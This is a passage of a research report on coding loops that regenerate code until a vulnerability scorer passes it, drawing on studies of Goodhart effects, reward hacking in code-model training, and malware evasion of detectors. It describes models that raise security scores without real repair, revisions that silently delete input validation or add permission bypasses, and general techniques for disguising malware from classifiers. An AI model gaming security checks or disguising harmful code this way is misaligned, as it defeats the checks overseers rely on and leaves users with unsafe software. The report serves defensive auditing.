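For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed *d*(*a* − *b* × *d*), where *d* is the square root of the pressure in nats, and *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. Under this formula, the gold score peaks at some pressure and returns to its starting value at four times that pressure. The researchers chose the formula using runs of up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted a run of up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

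These experiments reached about 10 nats of pressure. A blind loop would need a pass rate of about one in 22,000 to match that, so a loop that stops after a few attempts is unlikely to reach it. In cases B and C, the pressure is low by comparison, and the problem comes from the generator's mix of drafts.

Whether a proxy fails under pressure depends partly on how its largest errors are distributed. Extreme values are vanishingly rare in a light-tailed distribution such as human height, but in a heavy-tailed one such as wealth, a few people have thousands of times the average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model a score as true value plus an independent error and analyze the effect of accepting only results above a threshold. A blind loop does the same kind of filtering, except that it accepts only risk scores below a threshold.

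If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold makes the average value of the accepted results grow without limit. If the errors have heavy tails, heavier than those of the true values, the average eventually falls back to that of unselected results. An extremely good score then most likely comes from one extreme error, so it is almost useless as evidence of quality.

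They also simulated best-of-*n* with up to 65,536 drafts (about 10 nats), running 100 trials for each setting. In ordinary conditions, most of the variation in scores came from true value, not error. With normally distributed errors, which have light tails, the winner's true value rose throughout. In five of the six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it rose at first and began to fall somewhere between 100 and 1,000 drafts. In the sixth, it peaked only near the end of the range. With the most extreme error distribution, selection never produced a noticeable benefit.

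*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) turns the same idea into a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. If the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal and its errors have thick tails, accepting less than about the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%. Accepting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limits are much looser for normally distributed errors, about 12% at a correlation of 0.9. The share accepted is the pass rate, so with thick-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9, the 21% pass rate in case B would be below the 49% limit.

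Training is more exposed to heavy tails than selection is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that the best score among *n* drafts grows only as a power of log *n* for a broad family of heavy-tailed scores, though the family excludes the very heavy tails in the simulation above. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a trained model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while being no more useful than the original and having a KL divergence from it of almost zero nats. Penalising KL divergence, the usual safeguard, therefore cannot rule this out. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing it with Rényi divergence, a related measure that gives more weight to large increases in probability.

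To produce the effect, Kwa and colleagues added an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a small model's reward. The model first wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than normal, then text made up largely of that word. The researchers found no clear sign of heavy tails in the scores of the existing reward models they tested. They suggest that earlier experiments still found over-optimisation because scoring errors are not independent of quality.

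In one example, a scorer makes large random errors on drafts of middling quality and none on very good or very bad ones. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Yet as the threshold rises, the accepted drafts are almost all middling ones with lucky errors, so selection does not improve quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) found a worse case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, where good scores tended to come with large errors, which in turn tended to come with low quality. Stricter selection pushed the goal towards its minimum, and did so faster when the errors had lighter tails.

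For a risk scorer, this dependence matters more than heavy tails. A score between 0 and 1 cannot have heavy tails, but disguised code is by definition harmful code that the scorer rates as much safer than it is. Evidence that the scorer's errors are small on average doesn't show that a stricter threshold will help.

### Gaming and improvement

A generator that receives feedback can respond to the scorer, so research on strategic classification, which studies people who change their behaviour because an algorithm will judge them, becomes relevant. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) defines a response as improvement if it changes the underlying fact and as gaming if it changes only the prediction. These definitions don't depend on motive, so they can apply to a code generator.

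*Gaming Helps!* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a university that finds that school grades and the make of the parents' car both predict success. If admissions depend on grades, applicants study more and become better students, but if they depend on cars, families rent expensive ones for the visit. Assuming that doing well at school helps students later, grades are a causal feature, because changing them changes the outcome, whereas the car is non-causal.

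For the upload function in section 1, whether a visitor's filename can lead outside the folder is a causal feature. A line matching the pattern in a scanner's rule usually goes along with this fault but is not causal. Repairing the fault to clear the alert is improvement, and merely rewording the line is gaming. When a scorer uses non-causal features, gaming may take less work than improvement because it doesn't have to solve the security problem.

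A classifier that uses only a non-causal feature can still lead to improvement rather than gaming. Miller and colleagues construct a case where this happens because changing the cause along with the feature is easier than changing the feature alone. Something similar can happen with code if the standard repair is also the easiest way to clear an alert.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result consistent with this. GPT-5.4-mini revised its code for up to five rounds under different kinds of feedback, and hidden tests checked the results for function and security. With alerts from CodeQL as feedback, the share of programs that CodeQL rated secure rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the share that passed the hidden tests rose by 6.7. With feedback from a language model that judged the source code, the share that the judge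 rated secure rose by 16.0 points, but the share that passed the hidden tests did not rise.

The CodeQL revisions evidently included real repairs. The judge's result shows that a rising score isn't enough to establish improvement, even when the scorer seems sophisticated. It doesn't prove gaming, since some revisions may have removed harmless code that the judge marked down, or fixed a fault but broken the function.

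Bechavod and colleagues show that retraining a scorer on people's responses can shift it towards causal features, because the link between a gamed feature and the outcome weakens. This works only if the scorer's owner learns the true outcome after each response. For code, retraining on delivered drafts without checking whether they are safe would give the scorer no information about which unsafe drafts it had passed.

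### Training code models against vulnerability scores

The loop pushes hardest against the scorer when researchers use a vulnerability score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The most obvious way to game this reward is to write an empty program, the extreme case of the non-working code in section 1. Wu, Du and colleagues designed their system, SecCoderX, with this in mind (*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, 2026).

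Its scorer is a language model that looks for one named type of weakness in each program and gives 2 points if it finds none. On four collections of labelled code, it missed an average of 19% of vulnerable samples, and about 41% of its alarms were false. The safeguards compare each new program with the one the untrained model wrote for the same task. A program earns 1 point if it is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer, and loses 2 if it is less than half as long or far too long. Another term multiplies the security points by the length points and by a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with structural similarity to the untrained model's program.

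Including 1 point for correct formatting, an empty program that the scorer classifies as secure gets −3 points, while an insecure program of normal length gets 2. A program classified as secure can get up to 8 if its length and structure match the original. These terms discourage empty code but don't penalise disguised code. A program that keeps its fault and gets past the scorer can get the same 8 points as a safe one, and staying close to the original earns more than a repair that requires restructuring.

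The researchers trained three models and tested them on two benchmarks. The table gives the models' "effective safety rate", which counts only secure programs and weights each by how well it does its task.

| Model | CyberSecEval, before → after | CWEval, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.0% → 25.8% | 19.0% → 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 26.5% → 29.5% | 30.4% → 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.0% → 37.3% | 32.9% → 34.3% |

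The average gain is about 10% relative to the untrained models, but it is uneven. CyberSecEval has no unit tests, so a language model judged whether the programs worked. On CWEval, which tests programs by running them, one model improved clearly, one improved slightly, and one got slightly worse.

Wu and colleagues worried that the model would write empty code, but they did not report how often it did so without the safeguards. When they removed the length reward, functionality rose by 0.8 points and the safety rate fell by 5.7, nearly as much as when they removed the vulnerability reward. One would expect the opposite if the model had begun to write empty programs, although the comparison of structure may still have discouraged it from doing so. They hypothesize that the length limit keeps the model searching for small local repairs.

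ProSec, an earlier method that trains on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, raised CodeLlama's safety rate on CyberSecEval from 64% to 77%, but the functionality score fell from 36% to 14%. An operator who looked only at the safety rate would have missed this loss and chosen the ProSec-trained model.

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives a small example of a security score that fails to separate good code from bad. Its reward gave 60% of the weight to function and 40% to the absence of alerts from Bandit. In a pilot with 20 tasks per model, Bandit raised no alerts on any program from any version, even though 17 of the 20 programs from one trained version were not valid Python. Only one version passed any functional test, and it did so on a single task. The security reward gave the models nothing to learn from on these tasks, but the pilot is too small to show whether it would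 help elsewhere.

Le and colleagues compared rewards from a static analyser, a learned security scorer and their own system, FALCON, which runs attacks on the program and examines what happens. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Every version learned to increase its own training reward, but those trained with FALCON did better than the others on hidden tests of function and security. Combining FALCON with either of the other rewards worked better still.

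FALCON's reward is also deliberately designed to risk missing violations rather than raise false alarms. During training, a program loses the security reward only if an attack produces visible evidence of a violation, so a program on which every attack is inconclusive gets the full security reward. The researchers feared that false alarms would teach the model to write overcautious code that does less. An auditor should check how often "secure" meant that an attack ran and failed, and how often it meant that there was no evidence either way.

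Having another model check the training records for gaming is only a partial remedy. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, using 517 synthetic coding sessions, about half of which contained some way of earning a reward without doing the task. GPT-5.2, the best model they tested among those available in January 2026, scored 45% on detection when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Models had more trouble detecting tricks that depended on the meaning of the code than those visible in its form, and they did better when the group included more honest sessions.

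## What malware research shows about changing a program's appearance and keeping its behaviour

Regenerating code until a risk classifier passes it can select for disguised code only if the generator can write such code. Malware researchers, who search for disguised code on purpose, have shown that it is possible, but many of the programs they report as successes no longer work properly.

### Editing the input and editing the program

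Most learned malware detectors score a list of features that software extracts from a program, rather than the program itself. A feature is a measurable property, such as the file's size or whether it calls a certain system function. Drebin, an Android detector that researchers often use as a test case, uses a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks for a given permission or contains a given web address.

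An experimenter can edit the list of features that a classifier reads from a program, without changing the program itself, until the score drops below the threshold. Pierazzi and colleagues call this a feature-space attack, while a problem-space attack has to produce a real program. A successful feature-space attack doesn't provide that program, because a program can be converted into a feature list but a list can't be converted back. Many different programs share the same list, and many lists match no working program.

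Suppose a scorer counts the lines that write to disk, the imported libraries, and the total lines in the upload function from section 1. Changing the first number from one to zero in the list of counts takes a keystroke, but making the same change in the program stops the function from saving the file. A programmer could save the file another way, though that might need another library and several more lines, which would raise the other two counts.

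Pierazzi and colleagues call such by-products side-effect features. They can raise or lower the score, and predicting their effect is usually infeasible for real software, so the experimenter has to build each program and score it. Images are easier because the experimenter can set each pixel separately and still have an image.

The same paper proves that a disguised program can exist only if some permissible edit of the feature list would also fool the detector. It also proves that such an edit guarantees a disguised program if the attacker can give every feature any permissible value in a real program, which software seldom allows. The first result is useful to a scorer's owner because editing feature lists takes little compute. If an exhaustive search found no permissible edit that got a harmful program past the scorer, no rewritten version would get past it either. Finding such an edit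 would show only that a disguised version might exist.

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) compared editing an app's feature list with editing the app itself, using the malware detector Drebin and assuming an attacker who knows exactly how it works. Evading Drebin by editing the list took one change on average. Pierazzi and colleagues' earlier method, which copies pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones, changed about 21 features per app because each piece brought other features with it. On a hardened version of Drebin, the figures were 6 and 27. Scano and colleagues' own method makes smaller edits to real apps and needed no more feature changes than editing the list did, so the side effects of the earlier method had made Drebin look more robust than it was.

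### Four conditions for a disguised program

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that a disguised program has to meet, and they apply a little differently to generated code.

*Available transformations* are the changes someone can make to a program. A person who has only the compiled program can add to it more easily than rewrite it. A code generator has far more freedom because it can edit any line of the source code or rewrite it all.

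*Preserved behaviour* means that the new version still does the important things the original did, which for malware include causing harm. However, a coding loop preserves at most the function that the developer asked for (section 1).

*Plausibility* means the program looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Researchers find this hard to check automatically, so they often ask experts to judge samples. It is probably the easiest condition for a language model to meet, because a model normally writes ordinary-looking code. A reviewer looking for strange or garbled code may therefore miss a disguised draft.

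*Robustness to preprocessing* means that the disguise survives any cleaning done before the detector scores the program, such as removing code that never runs. One early Android attack only added entries to the file in which an app declares what it needs. This didn't change the app's behaviour, but a simple check for unused permissions could undo it. Pierazzi and colleagues also mention a detector of malicious PDF files that relied on whether a file contained fonts, which is unrelated to malice. Features like that are easy to exploit, but they are usually the first to change when somebody improves the model. An auditor can ask what a scorer strips out before it scores a draft, because every disguise meets this condition if the scorer strips out nothing.

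### Adding, substituting and hiding

Malware researchers study a few broad classes of change. Some add material that the program never uses, so that it shares more features with harmless programs. Others replace part of the program with an equivalent that looks different. Others keep part of the content compressed or encrypted until the program runs, so a static scanner has little to read.

Honest developers also leave old functions in place, swap one library for another and compress files to save space. A generator can therefore produce any of these changes without an attacker being involved, and a scorer that rejected them all would raise many false alarms. Hidden content can also look suspicious, so Pierazzi and colleagues avoided it. These three techniques don't change what the program does, so a dynamic test that triggers the harm can still detect it.

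Adding to a program is easier than removing from it because its parts depend on one another. Deleting a part breaks everything that relied on it unless a replacement does the same job. The unreachable web servers in section 1 show how removal can cause failures. New material that nothing uses should not affect the existing parts, so many experiments on software allow features to be added but not removed.

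Many detectors evidently rely on things that merely tend to accompany malice, the non-causal features of section 3, which helps explain why additions to a program can help malware evade them. Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, built an Android detector that uses only package names, developers' labels for groups of code. Under the same conditions, it did about as well as leading detectors, and sometimes better. A developer can change a package name without changing what the app does.

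Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, found similar shortcuts in their data. They were testing models that answer set questions about a file with a probability instead of written text. In a pilot, a file's stated compilation year separated malicious files from harmless ones with a ROC AUC of 0.83. This is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers removed the date and other shortcuts before they tested any model. They also recount an experiment in which adding text that never runs, but presents the program as legitimate, reversed 30 of a language model's 35 verdicts. This matters for coding loops because a language model that scores source code also reads text that never runs, including comments.

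### Testing whether the behaviour survived

Section 1 noted that no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. To see why, suppose a checker could decide this. For any program Q, let A be a program that runs Q silently and then prints "done", and let B be a program that runs forever and prints nothing. A and B behave alike exactly when Q never finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

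Many particular cases are still easy. Renaming a variable consistently throughout a program normally preserves its behaviour, and researchers can restrict themselves to changes with such a guarantee. But the guarantee doesn't cover bugs in the software that makes the change. Alternatively, researchers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. If the program behaves consistently from run to run, a mismatch shows that the change altered its behaviour, but a match doesn't rule out differences that these inputs failed to reveal.

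The value of a match also depends on what the test measures. A smoke test checks whether the modified app still packages and installs. A runtime test launches the app and checks for crashes or expected log messages. Scano and colleagues point out that neither shows that the malicious part still works, because it often runs in the background without responding to the screen or writing to the log. They reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android detectors, and none had compared detailed records of what an app did before and after the change.

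### The Android retest

Scano and colleagues compared original and modified apps by running each pair on a phone, with software simulating a user, and recording calls to functions that the Android and Java systems supply. They counted a modified app as working if it did not crash, made every call recorded from the original, and ran none of the inserted calls.

| Method | Passed the smoke test | Passed the log check | Matched the original's calls |
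|---|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, as released | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| A 2020 method that rewrites code | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| A 2023 method without inside knowledge of the detector | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Scano and colleagues | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

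Pierazzi and colleagues reported generating thousands of evasive apps in a few minutes each. In the retest, their released software built only 4 of 100 apps for Drebin, and none of the four ran. Scano and colleagues traced the problem to two components that did not work together. Once they fixed it, all 100 apps installed, so a smoke test that checked only installation would have passed them all. But all 50 they tried to run failed at startup because Android could not verify some of the added files. After a second repair all 50 ran, and 32 made the same calls as before, according to the paper's table (its text gives 38). The earlier failures to run therefore came from faults in the software, not from a limit on what the approach can do.

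The mismatches that remained after both repairs are more instructive, because this method only adds code. Even code that never runs has to be connected to the rest of the app, and Scano and colleagues attribute the missing calls to that connection. Adding code usually leaves a program's existing behaviour unchanged, but this still needs to be tested.

The 2020 method's result isn't directly comparable with the others, because the method could not produce any apps from the retest's own collection. The retest instead used 50 apps that the method's developers had released, and 30 of them crashed. The four failures of Scano and colleagues' own method seem to have had outside causes. Two of the apps broke even when the researchers unpacked and rebuilt them without any changes, and the recording tool missed part of the trace for the other two.

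The researchers compared rival methods with their own using a test they designed, so replication by another group would be useful. The test can also err in both directions. An app that has lost one call may still steal data, and four minutes of simulated use may never trigger the code that steals it. But the gap between 100 of 100 and 0 of 50 is far too large for these problems to explain.

Counting only working programs lowers the evasion figures a great deal. The 2023 method got 84% of its apps past Drebin within 40 attempts. Scano and colleagues multiplied this by the average share of the method's apps that worked, a little over half, and got 48% as the share that both worked and passed. This estimate assumes that broken apps pass as often as working ones. If broken apps pass more often, perhaps because they have lost something that the detector looks for, the true figure is lower.

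Evasion rates can also mislead if nobody checks how many of the original programs the detector missed. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports that 98.35% of the modified programs in one of its two collections got past an older classifier called EMBER. But it also reports that EMBER caught only 42.1% of the original malware used to build that collection, and that the researchers kept modified programs whether or not EMBER had flagged the originals. Much of the 98.35% may therefore be programs that EMBER would have missed without the changes.

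Broken programs also distort the figures for coding loops, because an operator who doesn't test behaviour counts the non-working code described in section 1 as a successful repair.

Disguise is still possible. After the same discount, Scano and colleagues' method got an estimated 86% of apps past Drebin, and most of its successes came within ten attempts. On apps from 2020 to 2022, 66% of the modified apps got past the most resistant detector within 10 attempts and 85% within 40, before the discount. These searches used the detector's score to choose the next change, as a guided retry can, so a low limit on retries may offer little protection against a search that uses scores well. An ordinary code generator may not search as effectively, since it isn't instructed to keep the harmful behaviour.

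The researchers also submitted 100 apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through about 70 antivirus products. On average, 27% of the products flagged the original apps and 13% flagged the modified ones. Part of this drop was unrelated to the apps' code, because the share fell to 22% when the researchers only re-signed the originals with a different certificate, which changes a file's digital fingerprint. About nine products still flagged the average modified app, which would give anyone who saw all the results good reason to suspect it.

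### Real malware that every scanner missed

Laboratory experiments show what a determined search can find. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from malware in circulation. They collected 3.2 million files that people submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They fetched the first scan results within a day of submission and checked again at least 90 days later. Antivirus companies update their products in the meantime, so the later results reveal files that the products missed at first.

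The researchers found 6,315 files that no product flagged at first but that at least five products flagged in a second scan at least 30 days later. The five had no known ties to one another, such as a shared owner or a licensed scanning engine. The researchers call these files the challenge set. In this report's terms, the files were disguised from all the products at first and plain to several of them later, though the files had not changed. Some may have gone unflagged at first only because they were new.

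The number doesn't measure how common such files are, because the researchers gathered as many of them as they could but capped the ordinary files at a fixed number per week.

Next they trained a standard classifier on the first 52 weeks of ordinary files and tested it on the last 12. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, it detected 94.48% of the malware and missed about 5.5%. The false alarm rate matters because almost any detector can catch more malware by rejecting more harmless files. Basciano and colleagues' system, for example, detected 93% of malware at a false alarm rate of 1.45% but only 59% at 0.1%.

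For the challenge set, Joyce and colleagues report two broader measures instead of a detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate. Both measures compare malicious files with the harmless files from the ordinary test set.

| Malicious files in the comparison | Share of all files that are malicious | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 50% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Families absent from the training data | 0.9% | not given | 0.899 |
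| Challenge set | 2% | 0.954 | 0.572 |

Measured by ROC AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a malicious file below a harmless one rose about fifteenfold, from 0.3% on the ordinary set to 4.6% on the challenge set. PR AUC is roughly the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold is loosened to catch more malware. It falls when malware is rarer, even if the detector is equally good, so the drop from 0.997 to 0.572 overstates the difference between the two sets.

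The middle row, which covers 2,709 files from 75 malware families that the classifier had never seen in training, gives a fairer comparison. These files were even rarer among the harmless files than the challenge files were, yet the classifier did much better on them, so rarity can't explain the poor result on the challenge set. The passage of time can't explain it either, because the challenge files came from all 64 weeks, most of which overlapped with the training data.

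Which detector ranks higher can also depend on the broad measure used. On the Android files in the challenge set, a classifier trained only on Android files had a higher ROC AUC than one trained on every file type (0.91 against 0.87), but a far lower PR AUC (0.24 against 0.76). An operator who runs a loop at one fixed threshold should ask for the miss rate at that threshold.

Good results on familiar data also don't reliably predict results on other data. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) reports a classifier that detected 97.5% of malware at a 1% false alarm rate on its own test data. The models were also tested on other collections, and the paper reports that the system "remains susceptible to severe drift".

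### Why survivors stay hard to catch

If detectors made independent mistakes, the challenge set would almost certainly be empty. Even if each of 70 products missed half of all malware, a malicious file would escape all of them only about once in a billion trillion times. But 6,315 files did escape, which shows that the products tend to miss the same malware.

Selection is part of the explanation, as in the chains of scorers in section 2. The files that remain have few of the signs that detectors generally look for, because other detectors have already removed most of the files that had them. A new detector that looks for similar signs therefore has little left to catch.

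The overlap is worse because the detectors are built in similar ways. CrowdStrike's *EMBER2024* (2025), a post from a security company that worked on the dataset, notes that most of the antivirus products already use machine learning to look for unfamiliar malware. The benchmark classifier also uses machine learning. Its design and training files were different, but its training labels came from later verdicts by the same products whose misses it was supposed to catch.

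The overlap also varies by kind of malware. *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware that experts had described in technical reports, lists one family in which more than 42 antivirus products flagged even the samples that were hardest to detect. Another family includes samples that no product flagged. Adding a scanner of the usual type may therefore help a lot with one kind of harmful code and not at all with another.

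Disguise that a search has fitted to one detector can work poorly against others. In 2018, Anderson and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose changes to Windows malware, with a reward whenever a program got past a classifier. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* reports that this worked on 10% to 24% of programs, depending on the collection, only about two percentage points better than choosing changes at random. On one collection, a median of 54 out of 65 commercial products flagged the original programs. The learned changes brought this down to 26, but random changes brought it down to 16. A later system of the same kind got 54% of programs past the classifier it had trained against, but only about 2% past commercial products on average. These systems had mostly learned changes specific to one classifier.

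In a coding loop, then, a second scorer is most useful when guided retries have fitted the code to the first scorer. It helps much less against the shared blind spots described in section 2, unless it works differently, for instance by running the code.

EMBER2024 also has a limit that applies to any scorer trained or tested on other scanners' verdicts. Its challenge set contains only malware that several products eventually recognised. The researchers labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it even on the later scan, so any malware that stayed undetected is among the harmless files. A classifier trained on those files learns to pass similar programs, and if it catches the mislabelled malware in testing, the detection counts as a false alarm.

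## What happens when language models revise code until a scanner is satisfied

Malware experiments don't show how often a model disguises code when it could also repair the fault or delete the function containing it. Several groups have run coding loops guided by a scanner, then examined the code with something other than that scanner. They found a lot of deletion and some real repair. The evidence of disguise is weaker, and the most striking result may be partly due to chance.

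### Revision without a scanner

Code can become less secure during revision even when no scanner is involved, so a scanner loop has to be compared with plain revision. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs in which static analysers and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. They asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to revise each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of request, which gave 400 revised programs, and no step rejected bad revisions. Static analysers and manual review found an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities per program in the first rounds and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% over five rounds.

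The number of vulnerabilities varied widely with the kind of request. Of the 387 distinct vulnerabilities, 158 came from requests for new features, 124 from requests for more speed or lower memory use, 67 from vague requests to improve the code, and 38 from requests for better security. In one chain of revisions, GPT-4o made a memory function faster by removing the check that kept it within its allotted memory. Even requests for better security left the programs less secure after ten rounds, although 27% of those revisions were improvements, mostly in the first three rounds.

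Chen and colleagues saw a similar decline in 96 chains with GPT-4o. In 43.7% of the chains, Semgrep found more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start.

Both experiments began with secure programs, so at first revision could introduce weaknesses but had none to fix. Revision looks more useful when the first draft is risky. *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2025) used 202 Python tasks that each tend to produce a particular weakness. A model criticised its own code and then rewrote it. A program counted as vulnerable if Semgrep and CodeQL both found the expected weakness. One round of criticism lowered the vulnerable share from 7.4% to 2.6% with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o-mini, two rounds lowered it from 7.7% to 3.2%, and a third brought no further gain.

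That loop did not use the scanners, so they are a fairer check than usual. But Bruni and colleagues warn that code might pass the scanners without being fixed. The revisions also lowered the share of GPT-4o-mini's HumanEval programs that passed their tests, from 87% to 77%.

### Hidden losses behind a clean scan

Chen and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a controlled test of a scanner gate. They took 24 short Python and Java programs, each with working defences and its own tests, and had GPT-5-Nano, a small model from 2025, revise them over ten rounds. Some chains of revisions had no gate. In others, Semgrep scanned each revision, and the gate rejected any that raised new alerts.

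A different model, Claude Opus 4.5, then reviewed the first and last versions of each program. It counted security defects that scanners tend to overlook, such as a missing check or weak error handling. In the table, a hidden loss means that this count rose over the chain. The reviewer did not influence which revisions passed, so it served as a held-out check.

| Gate | Chains with more serious Semgrep alerts | Chains with hidden losses | Lines added or deleted, all chains |
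|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Semgrep | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Unit tests | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Unit tests and Semgrep | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Full set of checks, described below | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

The zero for the Semgrep gate is automatic, because the gate rejected anything that would have raised it. The rise from 12.5% to 20.8% seems to show that the gate made hidden losses more common, and Kadam repeats it as an effect of the gate.

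The paper doesn't state how many chains these percentages are based on. But the researchers ran 96 chains per model in their main experiment (24 programs with four kinds of request), and every percentage in the table matches a whole number out of 96. If 96 is the right total, hidden losses occurred in 20 chains with the Semgrep gate and 12 with no gate.

If the gate made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 12% of the time (p ≈ 0.12). The 95% confidence interval for the gate's effect runs from about 2 percentage points fewer hidden losses to 19 points more. This test treats all the chains as independent, although both conditions used the same programs and requests. A matched test would be better, but it requires the number of chains that got worse under both conditions, which the paper doesn't report. Depending on that number, the matched test's p-value could be from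 0.008 to 0.22.

So it is unclear whether the gate increased hidden losses. There is better evidence that about a fifth of the chains ended with no new alerts but with code the reviewer judged weaker.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have attempted larger changes because it took a clean scan as a sign that the code was safe enough. They did not test this, and their figures count against it. The model changed slightly fewer lines with the Semgrep gate than without it, and hidden losses were just as common when the gate used only unit tests and no scanner.

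Selection of the kind described in section 2 doesn't explain the rise either. Each rejection gives the model another chance to write a loss that Semgrep can't detect, but without a gate, 96.2% of the revisions added no serious alert. If the gate rejected only the other 3.8%, blind retries could multiply the share of hidden losses by at most 1 ÷ 0.962, raising it from 12.5% to about 13%. The effect could be larger if the gate also rejected revisions for minor alerts, or if rejections changed how the model wrote. If neither happened, chance is the simplest explanation.

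The researchers describe three hidden losses, all of which they confirmed by hand:

- A user asked for simpler code, and the model deleted a function that validated input before it reached a database query. The query was still parameterised, meaning that the database treats the input as data and never as a command, so neither Semgrep nor CodeQL raised a new alert.
- A user asked for better performance, and the model replaced specific error handling with a block that silently discards every error.
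- A user asked for an administrator shortcut, and the model added a path that skips the permission checks.

Only the third case plainly gives an attacker a way in. In the first, the parameterised query still blocks the main attack that the validation guarded against, and the second mostly makes problems harder to notice. Many of the 20 chains may therefore have ended with weaker defences but no harmful code, so 20.8% is not an estimate of how often the loop produced disguised code. In all three cases, the loss of protection came from the user's request, not from an attempt to clear an alert, and Semgrep had no rule that covered it.

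The reviewer also adds uncertainty, because a language model may count differently each time it reads the same program. Comparing the first and last versions cancels a consistent bias but not random variation. The researchers don't report how often the count rises when the code hasn't changed.

### Checking that the defences are still there

To prevent these losses, Chen and colleagues built a system called SCAFFOLD-CEGIS. Before each round, it lists the parts of the program that security depends on, called anchors. It looks for functions with names such as `validate_` or `sanitize_`, and for functions that stand between a user's input and a sensitive operation such as opening a file. It also applies general rules for each type of task, such as a requirement to normalise every file path before using it.

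A revision must then pass all the tests, add no Semgrep alerts, stay within a limit on the number of changed lines, and keep the important anchors. If it fails any of these checks, the system gives the model the reason and stores the lesson for later rounds. Once the retries run out, the system returns to the previous version.

With these checks, hidden losses occurred in 2 of the 96 chains. By the same simple test as before, this rate is significantly lower than with the Semgrep gate (p < 0.001) or with no gate (p ≈ 0.006). The average program ended with slightly fewer hidden defects than it started with, while the average rose under every other method compared.

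However, the system completed only 77% of the requested changes, so it may have avoided some losses only because it never made the change. Incomplete changes can't fully explain the result, because the model still changed far more lines than it did under the combined gate of tests and Semgrep, where hidden losses were six times as common.

It is less clear which of the checks reduced the hidden losses. The researchers ran versions with some parts switched off, but reported only Semgrep alerts and completion rates for them. The anchors are the most likely candidate, since they protect the kind of code that the model deleted in the first example. The stored lessons evidently helped the model finish more tasks, since they raised the share of rejected revisions that succeeded on a retry from 23% to 53%.

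All the programs were single files of fewer than 400 lines, and GPT-5-Nano was the only model in this comparison. A stronger model might delete fewer defences, or delete them in ways that a list of anchors doesn't cover.

### Clean because the code is gone

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) tested PromSec, a method published by other researchers in 2024 that comes closer to a pure regenerate-until-pass loop. Bandit scans each draft, and if it raises an alert, a trained neural network alters the code to make it more secure. The language model then writes a new prompt based on the altered code and generates the next draft from it. The loop is meant to continue until Bandit finds nothing.

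The researchers ran PromSec on 1,140 Python tasks with unit tests. They counted a program as secure only if Bandit and two other scanners, CodeQL and Bearer, all found nothing.

| Share of programs, before → after PromSec | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts from Bandit | 75.4% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 74.5% |
| No alerts from Bearer | 64.5% → 73.3% | 64.0% → 68.6% |
| Passes all unit tests | 50.8% → 31.7% | 60.4% → 46.2% |
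| No alerts from any scanner and passes all tests | 32.2% → 24.5% | 37.7% → 35.6% |

With GPT-3.5, more programs passed the scanners, but the share that was both secure and working fell by nearly eight percentage points, far more than chance would explain. The two-point fall with GPT-4o could be chance. Bandit still flagged 15% of GPT-3.5's final programs and 25% of GPT-4o's, so the loop must often have stopped before the code passed.

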